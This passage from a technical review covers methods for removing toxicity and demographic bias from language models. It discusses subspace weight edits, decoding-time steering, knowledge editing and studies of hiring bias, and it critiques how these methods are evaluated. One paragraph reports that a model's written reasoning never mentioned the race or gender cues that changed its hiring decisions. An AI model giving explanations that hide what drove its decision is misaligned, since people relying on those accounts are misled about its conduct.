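ProFS, the method in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, removes a separate toxic subspace from each layer it edits:

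1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model. At each layer from about the middle upwards, subtract the representation of the non-toxic sentence in each pair from that of the toxic one, and put the differences in the rows of a matrix D.
2. Average the representations of the non-toxic sentences to get a vector **μ**, and remove the component along **μ** from every row of D.
3. Apply SVD to the result and keep the top k right singular vectors, **v**₁ to **v**ₖ.
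4. Replace the matrix W that holds the layer's value vectors with (I − **v**₁**v**₁ᵀ − … − **v**ₖ**v**ₖᵀ)W.

The researchers used two directions for GPT-2 Medium and ten for larger models. The second step protects ordinary grammar, because **μ** mostly promotes punctuation and words such as "the" and "and". With this step, GPT-2's toxicity fell from 48.0% to 26.8%, and its perplexity was 32.5. Without it, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

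ProFS worked equally well with the labels swapped in half the pairs. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of one row of the matrix, which doesn't change the directions SVD finds. DPO did worse as the share of swapped labels grew.

This robustness has a drawback. ProFS does not use the labels to decide what is toxic, so it removes whatever differs most within the pairs. The non-toxic sentences came from Wikipedia articles, and a text generator produced their toxic counterparts, so the pairs probably differed in formality too. In GPT-2, the words most closely linked to the second direction included insults, but also "really" and "kinda". The earlier example had the same problem, since most of its insulting messages were also informal.

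Duan and colleagues found that the layers also differ in how clearly they represent toxicity. In Qwen3 0.6B, the main direction from some middle layers promoted swear words, but the one from the last layer promoted words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting". Their method, GLOSS, therefore pools the directions from all layers and discards those that do not look toxic:

1. At each layer, subtract the feed-forward outputs for non-toxic sentences from those for their toxic counterparts, centre the differences, and apply SVD to get several candidate directions.
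2. List the tokens that each candidate promotes most, and calculate the share that appears on a list of bad words. A candidate with four listed words among its top ten scores 0.4.
3. Keep the candidates whose scores are more than one or two standard deviations above the average.
4. Apply principal component analysis to these candidates, and keep enough components to explain 75% or 80% of their variance. The result is a single toxic subspace for the whole model.
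5. Project this subspace out of the feed-forward weights in the chosen layers, as in the last step of ProFS.

The final subspace had between 5 and 14 dimensions in the six models tested, less than half a per cent of each model's dimensions.

As evidence that layers share toxic directions, Duan and colleagues took a direction **d** from a middle layer, multiplied it by 100, and added it to **x**, the average representation of harmless text, at the first and last layers. The top-scoring tokens became swear words. This result was almost inevitable because the token scores for **x** + 100**d** are the scores for **x** plus 100 times the scores for **d**, so with a large enough multiple, the top tokens for **d** rank first at any layer. Better evidence is that the directions from layers 20 and 21 of Qwen3 were nearly identical, although directions from other layers were less alike.

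### How the weight edits compare with training

The table shows Duan and colleagues' results on the RealToxicityPrompts openings for two of the six models. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text. Consistency is the similarity between the model's text on a subject and a Wikipedia text on the same subject, so higher is better.

| Method | Qwen3 8B: toxicity | Perplexity | Consistency | Llama 3.1 8B: toxicity | Perplexity | Consistency |
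|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 10.60 | 0.436 | 0.427 | 9.71 | 0.389 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.415 | 10.73 | 0.407 | 0.368 | 10.88 | 0.376 |
| DPO | 0.392 | 11.28 | 0.422 | 0.275 | 10.71 | 0.362 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 12.47 | 0.412 | 0.296 | 11.59 | 0.325 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 11.38 | 0.417 | 0.245 | 11.16 | 0.339 |
| Self-examination | 0.243 | 10.62 | 0.435 | 0.248 | 9.71 | 0.389 |

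GLOSS had lower toxicity and lower perplexity than ProFS on all six models, though on Gemma 2 9B the difference in toxicity was only 0.003. Both edits used 500 pairs, while fine-tuning and DPO used 2,000. Duan and colleagues also removed random subspaces of the same size, which changed toxicity by at most 0.014 on any model. The benefit of GLOSS therefore comes from the specific directions it removes.

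In self-examination, shown in the last row of the table, the model checks its own continuation and, if the text seems harmful, tries again up to three times before declining to answer. This reduced toxicity about as much as GLOSS did on both models, with almost no change in the other scores. It takes extra computation, and those scores may not reflect any loss of usefulness from declining to answer. But where the extra computation is acceptable, editing the weights may be unnecessary.

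The evidence on general abilities is stronger for ProFS. On the four larger models, it changed average accuracy across seven tests of reading, reasoning and common sense by less than 0.7 percentage points. On Mistral 7B, for example, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 63.6%. With DPO, the same model scored 65.3%, but its toxicity was 36.4%, compared with 30.4% with ProFS. On a fine-tuned version of Mistral, DPO removed slightly more toxicity than ProFS.

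An independent comparison of these edits with a wider range of methods would help. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, surveyed 27 papers on improving models without gradient-based training and found that most rarely examined side effects. ProFS was the only weight edit in the survey, but Si and colleagues left it out of their own tests because they were studying safety broadly, not just toxic language.

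### Steering away from toxicity while the model runs

Some methods leave the weights alone and act on each token as the model writes. SASA, from Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, starts with a linear classifier trained on the model's representations of two million online comments. The classifier uses the LDA direction described earlier. Before choosing the next token, SASA works out how far the text would be on the non-toxic side of the boundary with each likely candidate added. It converts these distances, or margins, into positive numbers that add up to one, and changes the candidate's score to

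new score = original score + β × converted margin.

A larger β makes the edit stronger. With β = 500, a difference of 0.0046 between two candidates' converted margins changes their relative probability tenfold, because e^(500 × 0.0046) ≈ 10. Ko and colleagues proved that this rule optimally balances a high expected converted margin against staying close to the original probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. In their example, a hostile message ends with "I wish you", and SASA reduces the probability of "die" from 0.03 to 0.003.

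DeStein, from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, adds steering vectors to the attention heads. Its examples come from the model itself:

1. Let the model write 10,000 texts without a prompt, and keep the 500 with the highest toxicity scores.
2. Ask GPT-4 to rewrite each one politely with the same meaning, and discard pairs in which the model finds one text much more probable than the other.
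3. At each attention head, average the difference between the polite and toxic representations.
4. While the model runs, add this vector to the head's output, multiplied by an overall strength and by a probe's accuracy at detecting toxicity from that head.

The last factor should concentrate the edit in the heads where toxicity is easiest to detect, but even a head with no information about toxicity gets about half the maximum weight, because a probe that guesses is right about half the time. In a test on 100 prompts, giving all heads the same weight made almost no difference. The choice of examples mattered much more. The mean worst toxicity was 0.203 with pairs from the model's own texts and 0.327 with pairs from an existing detoxification dataset.

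Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, edit only the last layer. They let the model continue 2,000 toxic openings and score each whole continuation for toxicity. They then remove one token at a time, and label a token toxic if removing it lowers the score enough. For each toxic token, they calculate the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the representation **h**. This gradient is the direction in which to change **h** to make the token more likely. SVD of these gradients gives the toxic subspace, and the edit removes half of **h**'s component in it.

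Scoring whole continuations was meant to capture toxicity that depends on context, but the gradient largely undoes this. If the scores come directly from multiplying **h** by the unembedding matrix, the gradient is

**w**ᵧ − (p₁**w**₁ + p₂**w**₂ + …),

where **w**ⱼ is the unembedding vector for token j and pⱼ its probability. This is the toxic word's own vector minus the average vector for the words the model expected. Context affects which words count as toxic, but the edit still works by making particular words less likely.

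The table gives the results for all three methods, with perplexity in the last two columns.

| Method | Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.43 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| DeStein | GPT-2 Large | 0.56 | 0.20 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| DeStein | Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.30 | 17.7 | 29.2 |
| Last-layer edit | Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
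| Last-layer edit | GPT-2 Medium | 0.54 | 0.54 | 30.0 | 30.2 |

The methods cannot be ranked from these figures because each was tested differently. For SASA and DeStein, toxicity is the highest Perspective score among 25 continuations of each opening, averaged over all openings. But SASA was tested only on openings chosen because they tend to produce abuse, while DeStein was tested on an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic ones. For the last-layer edit, toxicity is an average Detoxify score. Perplexity was measured on the generated text for the first two methods and on Wikipedia text for the third.

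The comparisons within each study are more informative. SASA slightly outperformed RAD, a method that needs a separate model to judge each candidate, with mean worst toxicity of 0.43 against 0.48 at similar perplexity. It was also more effective on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, reducing toxicity from 0.73 to 0.23. DeStein added 14% to the running time of GPT-2 Large. On Llama 2 13B, it lowered MMLU accuracy from 55.7% to 53.0%, the same loss as fine-tuning on non-toxic text.

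The last-layer edit left average accuracy on seven general tests almost unchanged but had practically no effect on the toxicity of GPT-2 Medium. Singh, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because ProFS reduced the same model's toxicity from 54% to 24% in their own tests. On Mistral 7B, editing only when a classifier predicted toxicity gave better results, with toxicity falling to 28.6% and a perplexity of 8.6 instead of 9.2.

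Features from sparse autoencoders could allow a more precise choice of what to suppress, perhaps separating threats from swearing. There is little evidence for this. Only one of the 27 papers in the survey by Si and colleagues steered with such features, and it targeted safety and truthfulness in general. Si and colleagues could not test this kind of method because they lacked open-source code and trained autoencoders.

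### Removing the swearing and keeping the claim

Many of these methods choose words or directions by how closely they match obvious abuse, and the classifiers that score their output also give swearing high toxicity scores. When Ko and colleagues added a ban on 403 words to SASA, average maximum toxicity on Llama 2 7B fell from 0.43 to 0.18, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. This suggests that much of the toxicity left after steering came from a short list of words.

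An example from Duan and colleagues shows how little may need to change. They asked several models to continue "Get your head out of your... let's be polite here". The original Qwen3 14B wrote "your ass", and the continuation scored 0.855. With GLOSS applied, it wrote "your posterior and get to work!" and scored 0.011. The second continuation is just as rude but has no swear word.

Lowering the scores of toxic words can leave a harmful claim in place. Suppose a model is writing a post about a clinic and has reached "Don't take your kids there, the". The next word could be "idiots", with a score of 5, or "staff", with a score of 4. If these are the only candidates, "idiots" has a probability of 73%. An edit that lowers its score by 4 reduces this to 5%, so the model almost always writes "staff". The edit doesn't change the rest of the sentence, "water down the vaccines", because none of those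 words is toxic. The finished post is polite, but it still makes a false accusation that could keep children from getting vaccinated.

Real outputs follow this pattern. Singh, Xu and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the opening "So, I'm starting to think she's full". The original continuation used a swear word and had a toxicity score of 0.93. The edited continuation began "of it", which also accuses her of talking nonsense, and scored 0.0006. That accusation is usually harmless, but the same kind of edit would also soften the wording of a dangerous accusation while leaving its meaning intact.

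The toxic subspace may not capture polite hostility. For example, "People like you should leave this work to others" contains no words that would appear on a bad-word list. A direction that promoted such sentences would score zero in GLOSS's second step and be discarded in the third. Duan and colleagues note that a classifier or a measure of implicit bias could replace the list. This would help only if the replacement scored whole sentences, since the individual words in this insult are harmless.

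Scoring only short continuations also limits what the tests can detect. Duan and colleagues scored ten tokens per continuation. Ko and colleagues used about 20, as did Singh, Xu and colleagues. A model could begin politely and turn abusive in the third sentence without affecting its score.

### Dialects, identities and reports of abuse

Detoxification can also suppress text that is not toxic, because of the detector errors that Gehman and colleagues warned about. In 2021, Albert Xu and others found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that detoxified models became worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. Johannes Welbl and others found a similar loss that year in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, and also found that after strong detoxification, people often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it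 still rated as toxic.

Those studies predate the subspace edits, but the directions GLOSS removes raise the same concern. In Llama 3.1 8B, the words most closely linked to the second toxic direction include "Male", "male", "female", "Female" and a word for rape. In GPT-J, they include "males" and "Females". Removing these directions might make the models worse at writing about gender, sexual health or sexual violence, even in text that is not abusive.

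In one example from Duan and colleagues, editing two models replaced a sexual assault with a man going through a woman's belongings. The prompt was an opening in which a woman reports that a man "shoved his hand". The original GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B both described him groping her. The edited GPT-J wrote that he had reached into her coat pocket and tried to take her phone, and the edited Llama had him go through her wallet. The toxicity score fell from 0.97 to 0.01 for GPT-J and from 0.88 to 0.12 for Llama.

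The paper presents these as successes, and they do meet the task of continuing an invented story without explicit language. But the same edit could be dangerous in a model that summarises police statements or answers victims' questions. These examples don't show that the edit would alter facts already in a prompt, so a developer should test for this with reports of abuse in plain, non-graphic language.

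The usual quality checks could easily miss such damage. The tests of ProFS, GLOSS and the last-layer edit all measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is formal Standard English. ProFS also took its non-toxic examples from Wikipedia. An edit could make a model much worse at African American English without affecting its perplexity on Wikipedia text. A better test would compare perplexity before and after the edit on harmless texts in several dialects and harmless texts about different groups.

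Training labels can add to the problem. Ko and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if it had any toxicity rating above zero, so the comments labeled toxic may include many harmless ones that a few raters misjudged.

SASA reduced one gender difference in toxicity. Without it, 6.6% of openings about American actresses led Llama 2 7B to produce at least one toxic continuation, compared with 3.1% for actors. Ko and colleagues report that SASA balanced the two rates and lowered toxicity overall. This is a real improvement if Perspective scores text about both groups fairly, but it does not show whether the model still writes about both equally well.

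### When a safe answer is meaningless

A broken model can get an excellent toxicity score, as happened when ProFS was run without its centring step. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, examined this problem in two methods that change a model's weights to make it answer a harmful request safely. DINM compares the model's representations of safe and unsafe text to decide where to edit, then updates the weights there. FT-M fine-tunes the model on a harmful request paired with a safe answer. Both methods use training rather than projecting out a subspace, so the results apply only indirectly to ProFS and GLOSS.

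Dong and colleagues edited six models against 50 harmful requests. A classifier labeled the answers safe or unsafe, and a separate program checked for extreme repetition. With ten training steps at a fairly high learning rate, DINM eliminated nearly all unsafe answers, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost nothing but repeated text. An answer such as "Car. Car. Car. Car." counts as safe because it gives no harmful instructions. Only Qwen2 7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

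Gentler edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers. Dong and colleagues therefore chose the settings for their later tests by counting both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. They edited each model against ten harmful requests in turn, keeping the earlier edits in place and testing all ten requests after each edit. Even with the chosen settings, combining several edits often caused problems.

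| Model | Effect of adding edits with DINM |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2 7B | Results worsened after more than eight edits |
| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B | Repetition increased sharply |
| Ministral 8B | Unsafe answers increased |

Dong and colleagues applied the edits in only one order, so another order might give different results. But a method whose results depend on the order would be hard to use in practice, since developers add edits as new problems appear.

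Subspace edits may be less prone to this kind of collapse because they remove a few directions in one step, but their outputs still need the same check. After GLOSS, Qwen3 8B continued the opening about politeness by repeating "I'm not interested in your business", and scored 0.012. The unedited models also repeated themselves on some openings, so the check should compare how often repetition occurs before and after the edit.

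Dong and colleagues also translated 100 test items from English into eight other languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. When they edited and tested models in the same language, only DINM on Qwen2 7B worked consistently. Other models did much worse, especially in Hindi and Bengali. Edits made in English mostly failed to carry over to the other languages, again except with DINM on Qwen2 7B.

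GLOSS could have a similar weakness. Duan and colleagues tested it on English prompts, and an English bad-word list would miss directions that promote insults only in Hindi. A developer whose users write in several languages should therefore test the edit in each language, with speakers who can recognise both insults and meaningless answers.

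## Reducing demographic bias

Demographic bias is often harder to detect than toxicity because it rarely shows in a single answer. If a model rejects a woman's CV, the rejection does not show whether the model would have accepted the same CV with a man's name on it. The goal of an edit is also less clear, because "debiasing" can mean removing a demographic attribute from the model's representations, making its decisions independent of that attribute, or keeping stereotypes out of its text.

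Suppose two nurses, Ana and Tom, have CVs that are identical except for their names. Three systems each encode a CV as two coordinates, one for gender and one for experience. Each system also scores the CV and writes a one-line reference.

| System | Code for Ana | Code for Tom | Ana's score | Tom's score | Reference for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (−1, 4) | 4 | 4 | "A skilled nurse." |
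| B | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | 4 | 4 | "She is a caring nurse." |
| C | (3, 4) | (−1, 4) | 3 | 5 | "A skilled nurse." |

System A makes a fair decision, although a probe could read gender from its codes. System B uses "she" for every nurse, although its codes contain no gender information. System C writes neutral references but still gives Ana a lower score. Removing bias from the codes, the decision or the text therefore doesn't generally remove it from the other two. The one exception is that if the code carries no information about gender and the score depends only on the code, the score can't depend on gender either.

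Standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men have the required licence. An employer who interviews exactly the licensed applicants passes a swap test, since changing an applicant's gender wouldn't change the decision. Licensed women and licensed men also have the same chance of an interview. But the employer fails a third standard, equal interview rates, by interviewing 40% of the women and 60% of the men. To interview 50 of each, the employer would have to invite ten women without a licence and turn away ten men with one, which would break the other two standards. Attribute editing fits the swap test best, because it can remove the effect of gender on a decision but can't change who has a licence.

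### Realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real CVs from information technology, changed the name on each to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked a model whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work. In all four open models, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less.

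The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. The race gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models in mid-2025, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the Meta text. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 with some single instructions.

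Every gap favoured Black over White candidates or women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size. Two of the four instructions included an explicit warning against favouring disadvantaged groups, so the gaps went against those instructions, though some employers might welcome gaps in this direction.

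The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic cues changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted a CV under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same CV under the name "Todd Baker". It described a career in government and the military as transferable for Williams but counted the same career against Baker.

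Karvonen and Marks edited the open models with race and gender directions taken from a separate dataset, built on 116 scenario templates that a language model had written about decisions such as hiring and lending. They applied the midpoint shift described earlier to every token at every layer. The remaining gaps were always below 2.5 points and usually below 1. This is good evidence that the directions also work on new material, because real CVs look very different from one-paragraph scenarios.

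A second test replaced the names with a subtler cue, membership of a college's alumni network. Each CV listed either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap too, although its directions came from explicit signals. The colleges may also differ in prestige or academic focus, but Karvonen and Marks see the edit's success as their best evidence that the models were responding to race. Their interpretation is plausible but not conclusive, since a race direction could also contain some information about prestige, just as a toxicity direction can contain information about informality.

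The edit lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3.7 points, with the largest drop on Gemma-3 12B. It also changed how often each model recommended an interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% |

With simple prompts, the interview rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias, but this does not fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Raising every group to the level of the most favoured one would lift the average by about half the race gap plus half the gender gap. Even if both gaps were 12 points, the average would rise by only about 12 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit therefore probably also made the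 model more lenient with everyone. An employer would notice this change, but a test that measures only gaps would not detect it.

Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan had less success in 2025. They used distributed alignment search to find a race subspace in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. This method trains a rotation of the representation until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between two inputs changes the output in the intended way. According to Karvonen and Marks, erasing the subspace cut the bias by about half, but the subspace generalised poorly to other prompt templates.

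Several differences between the studies could explain the results. Distributed alignment search optimises its subspace for the output on its training prompts, so it may fit quirks of one template, whereas a mean difference over many scenarios tends to average such quirks out. The search also usually targets one layer and one position. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and position, so later layers could not copy information about race from unedited tokens. Their models were also much larger. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, the safest conclusion is that transfer to new prompts is possible but needs testing for each model and method.

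### Removing stereotypes selectively

A midpoint shift interferes with race and gender wherever the model represents them, which is more than many uses call for. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a model can lose its stereotypes and still recognise demographic groups. They gave Gemma-2 9B lists of eight words and told it to attach a label to each one. There were five tasks:

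- Two tested recognition, by asking for the race or the gender that a name suggests.
- Two tested stereotypes, by asking for the race or gender of a profession such as "janitor" or "engineer".
- The last asked for the level of education that goes with a profession, where some association is legitimate.

For the profession tasks, they measured bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = Σ p(c) log [p(c)/r(c)],

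where p(c) is the share of answers in category c and r(c) is a reference share. The reference was an even split for race and gender, and official US employment figures for education. With logarithms to base 2, a profession that the model labels female half the time scores 0 for gender, and one it always labels female scores 1. A low score is not proof of good judgement, since a model that assigned races to janitors at random would score 0. Declining to answer would be more sensible, but the task does not allow it.

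The researchers looked for sparse autoencoder features in two ways. Attribution features are those whose removal would most change the probability of the model's answer, as estimated from gradients. Correlation features are those whose activity most closely tracks a demographic label. For each kind, the researchers set the top 100 features in each layer to zero. The table shows the results when the race and gender features came from the name tasks and the education features came from the education task.

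| Measure | Before | Attribution features removed | Correlation features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race bias, professions | 0.910 | 0.599 | 1.125 |
| Race accuracy, names | 94.9% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Gender bias, professions | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.656 |
| Gender accuracy, names | 87.3% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Education bias, professions | 1.692 | 2.969 | 1.172 |

Removing the attribution features cut race bias by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by only two points. Gender bias fell by just 6%. The reduction in race bias is an average across jobs. Bias fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters. Few of the removed features had an obvious link to race or gender. The ones that Shan and Mueller describe respond to dates, computer code and technical prose, which suggests that the model uses formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with particular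 groups.

For education, removing the attribution features raised the bias by 75.5%. The model defaulted to the most common answer, a bachelor's degree, for nearly every profession. Before the edit, it assigned counsellors a master's degree 75% of the time and a bachelor's 25%. Afterwards, it assigned them a bachelor's 86% of the time and a high school education 14%. The features had apparently helped the model make legitimate distinctions between professions.

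Removing the correlation features instead lowered education bias by 31%, but partly by making the answers more varied. For lawyers, the model had always answered with a doctoral degree, but now it answered doctoral 43% of the time, master's 29% and bachelor's 29%. For teachers, 12% of the answers changed to "high school". The answers may be closer to the reference statistics overall without being better for individual jobs.

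The separation between stereotype and recognition also depended on the prompt format. When the label came before the word instead of after it, removing any of the tested sets of race features worsened name recognition and increased race bias. At least for race, this weakens the paper's conclusion that the two mechanisms are independent.

Results were more encouraging on WinoGender, which uses full sentences to test whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In the hardest sentences, the pronoun goes against the gender stereotype for the occupation. Removing gender attribution features raised accuracy on those sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%. But removing correlation features raised it to 78.6%, so the improvement may have little to do with how the researchers chose the features.

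In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) found a related problem with single neurons. They compared pairs of prompts that differ in one demographic word, scored each neuron by the absolute size of its change between the two prompts, and set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, zeroing these neurons sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it.

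This happens because neurons are scored by absolute value, which ignores whether they push towards or against a stereotype. Suppose one neuron pushes an answer towards a stereotype by 3 and another pushes against it by 2, for a net push of 1. Both respond strongly to the demographic word, so both score highly. Removing only the first changes the net push to −2, and removing only the second raises it to 3. An edit can therefore push the bias in the wrong direction even if it barely affects general abilities. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing at most 40 neurons preserved 99.5% of the model's performance on reasoning and knowledge tests.

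### Spillover from one kind of bias to another

If a model's representations of gender, race and religion overlap, an edit aimed at one may change the others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tests this on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two of its four methods are subspace edits, which project a bias direction out of either the second-to-last layer or the last five layers. The other two are a prompt requesting unbiased answers and BiasEdit, which trains small networks to change the model's weights.

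They measured the results with StereoSet, a set of short contexts that each come with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, the next one might be that he speaks no English, that he is a teacher, or that dogs have funny tails. The coherence score, L, is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers at least one of the related continuations to the unrelated one. The stereotype score, S, is the percentage in which it finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The combined score is

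L × min(S, 100 − S)/50.

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If an edit improves S to 55 but reduces L to 75, the score drops to 67.5, because the loss of coherence outweighs the reduction in bias.

Chand and colleagues tested 160 edits, applying each method to each model with four targets (race, gender, religion and profession). The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 33 edits (20.6%). Of the 480 scores for untargeted biases, 31.5% got significantly worse. Targeting race, for example, lowered the combined score by an average of 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for profession.

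These totals mix all four methods, so they do not show how much spillover comes from subspace edits. BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for its target in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for the prompt, 42.5% for projection at five layers and 35% for projection at one layer. An edit with random effects would lower the score about half the time, so the projections did no better than chance.

That failure may reflect problems with these particular projections more than a limit of subspace edits in general. The researchers took the bias direction from the last layer but applied it at earlier ones, where the same attribute may lie along a different direction. They also set the component to zero instead of a neutral value, and zeroing has damaged other models. Religion seemed especially prone to spillover, but it had only 78 test items, so one changed answer moves its score by 1.3 points.

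Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, studied spillover from further training, without editing a subspace. They used DPO to train three models on 3,847 gender questions from BBQ, a question-answering test in which the right answer is "unknown" when the passage gives too little information. They then tested the models on the other categories. Overall accuracy rose in every category for every model, which looks like beneficial spillover, but physical appearance showed a different pattern when the questions were split by how much information they gave.

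| Model | Too little information: before | After | Enough information: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

After the training, the models more often named a person when the passage gave no grounds for it. On Llama, accuracy on such questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 points for disability. A general tendency to name someone can't fully explain these drops, because accuracy on the equivalent questions about race rose in all three models. Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy but not the direction of the errors, so it is unclear whether the new mistakes follow stereotypes.

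The declines on Mistral and Llama are large enough to take seriously. The evidence for Qwen is weaker, and the significance of its 2.4-point decline is doubtful, because the table with its results contains errors. One p-value is 1.611, which is impossible, and another is 0.453, which is too high for a rise of nearly 14 points on 432 questions.

There is less direct evidence about spillover from subspace methods than the general warnings suggest. It includes the projections by Chand and colleagues and the experiments by Shan and Mueller, where removing the attribution features for education lowered gender and race bias by about 10% each but made education bias much worse. Spillover can therefore help as well as harm. A developer who edits out gender bias should measure bias related to race, disability and other attributes before and after the edit, and should score questions that give enough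 information to answer separately from those that don't.

### What an anonymised CV still reveals

Many employers try to prevent bias by deleting names from CVs. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the personal details that remain. They generated 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. The resulting 4,000 variants had no names, and all variants for the same job had the same qualifications.

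Models could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. Models inferred ethnicity mainly from languages. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for ethnicity was about 0.97 when the CV listed languages and 0.13 without any of the added details. Models inferred gender from several weaker clues. With languages alone, the F1 score for gender was 0.47. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. Deleting only the most obvious clue may therefore achieve little, because models can still use the others.

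The clues also affected how the models rated the CVs. Across 18 models, CVs that suggested Chinese men ranked highest on average, and those that suggested Malay and Indian candidates tended to rank lowest. The difference between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6 to 7 points, whether models compared two CVs or scored each separately. Asking the models for a short explanation did not reliably reduce the bias.

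Tan and colleagues chose openly stereotypical details, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to such details, and real CVs might produce smaller gaps. Some details may also seem useful for the job. The researchers excluded advertisements that required a particular language, but a model could still treat Mandarin as an advantage in a Singapore office. A human recruiter might do the same, and whether that counts as bias depends on the work.

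Nobody has yet tried a subspace edit on these CVs. The college test suggests that such an edit could reduce the effect of these clues, because the edit acts on what the model infers rather than on particular words. But if languages determine ethnicity almost completely, removing every trace of ethnicity must also remove most of the information about languages, by the same bound that applied to food and film reviews. That would be a serious loss when hiring an interpreter. The employer could instead neutralise the effect of ethnicity on the decision and check separately that the required language still counts.

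The favoured groups also differ between studies. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 US occupations and stated each candidate's group outright. Post-trained models, which have been adapted to instructions and human preferences, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

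Wang and colleagues compared ten of these models with versions that had no post-training. They found that post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled candidates. The training data may be one cause. In the safety data for Olmo 3, a model with fully open training data, disability appeared less often than race or gender, and texts that argue for equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender.

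Because the direction of the bias varies, steering a model towards a group the developer assumes is disadvantaged could widen the gap. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, a vector that favoured women would have widened it. A midpoint shift avoids this risk because it gives both groups the same target, whichever the model favours.

### Equal decisions with unequal scores behind them

A model can pass a swap test and still represent groups differently in a way that could affect later decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked in Gemma-2 2B and 9B and Llama 3 8B for a direction that represents a person's expertise. They took the mean difference between sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences by beginners, then measured how far other prompts lay along that direction.

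To check that the direction matters, they steered along it while the models judged the same 111 CVs that Karvonen and Marks used. Without steering, Gemma-2 2B recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates. Adding the expertise vector raised this to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered it to 24.8%. On Llama, subtracting the vector lowered the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%.

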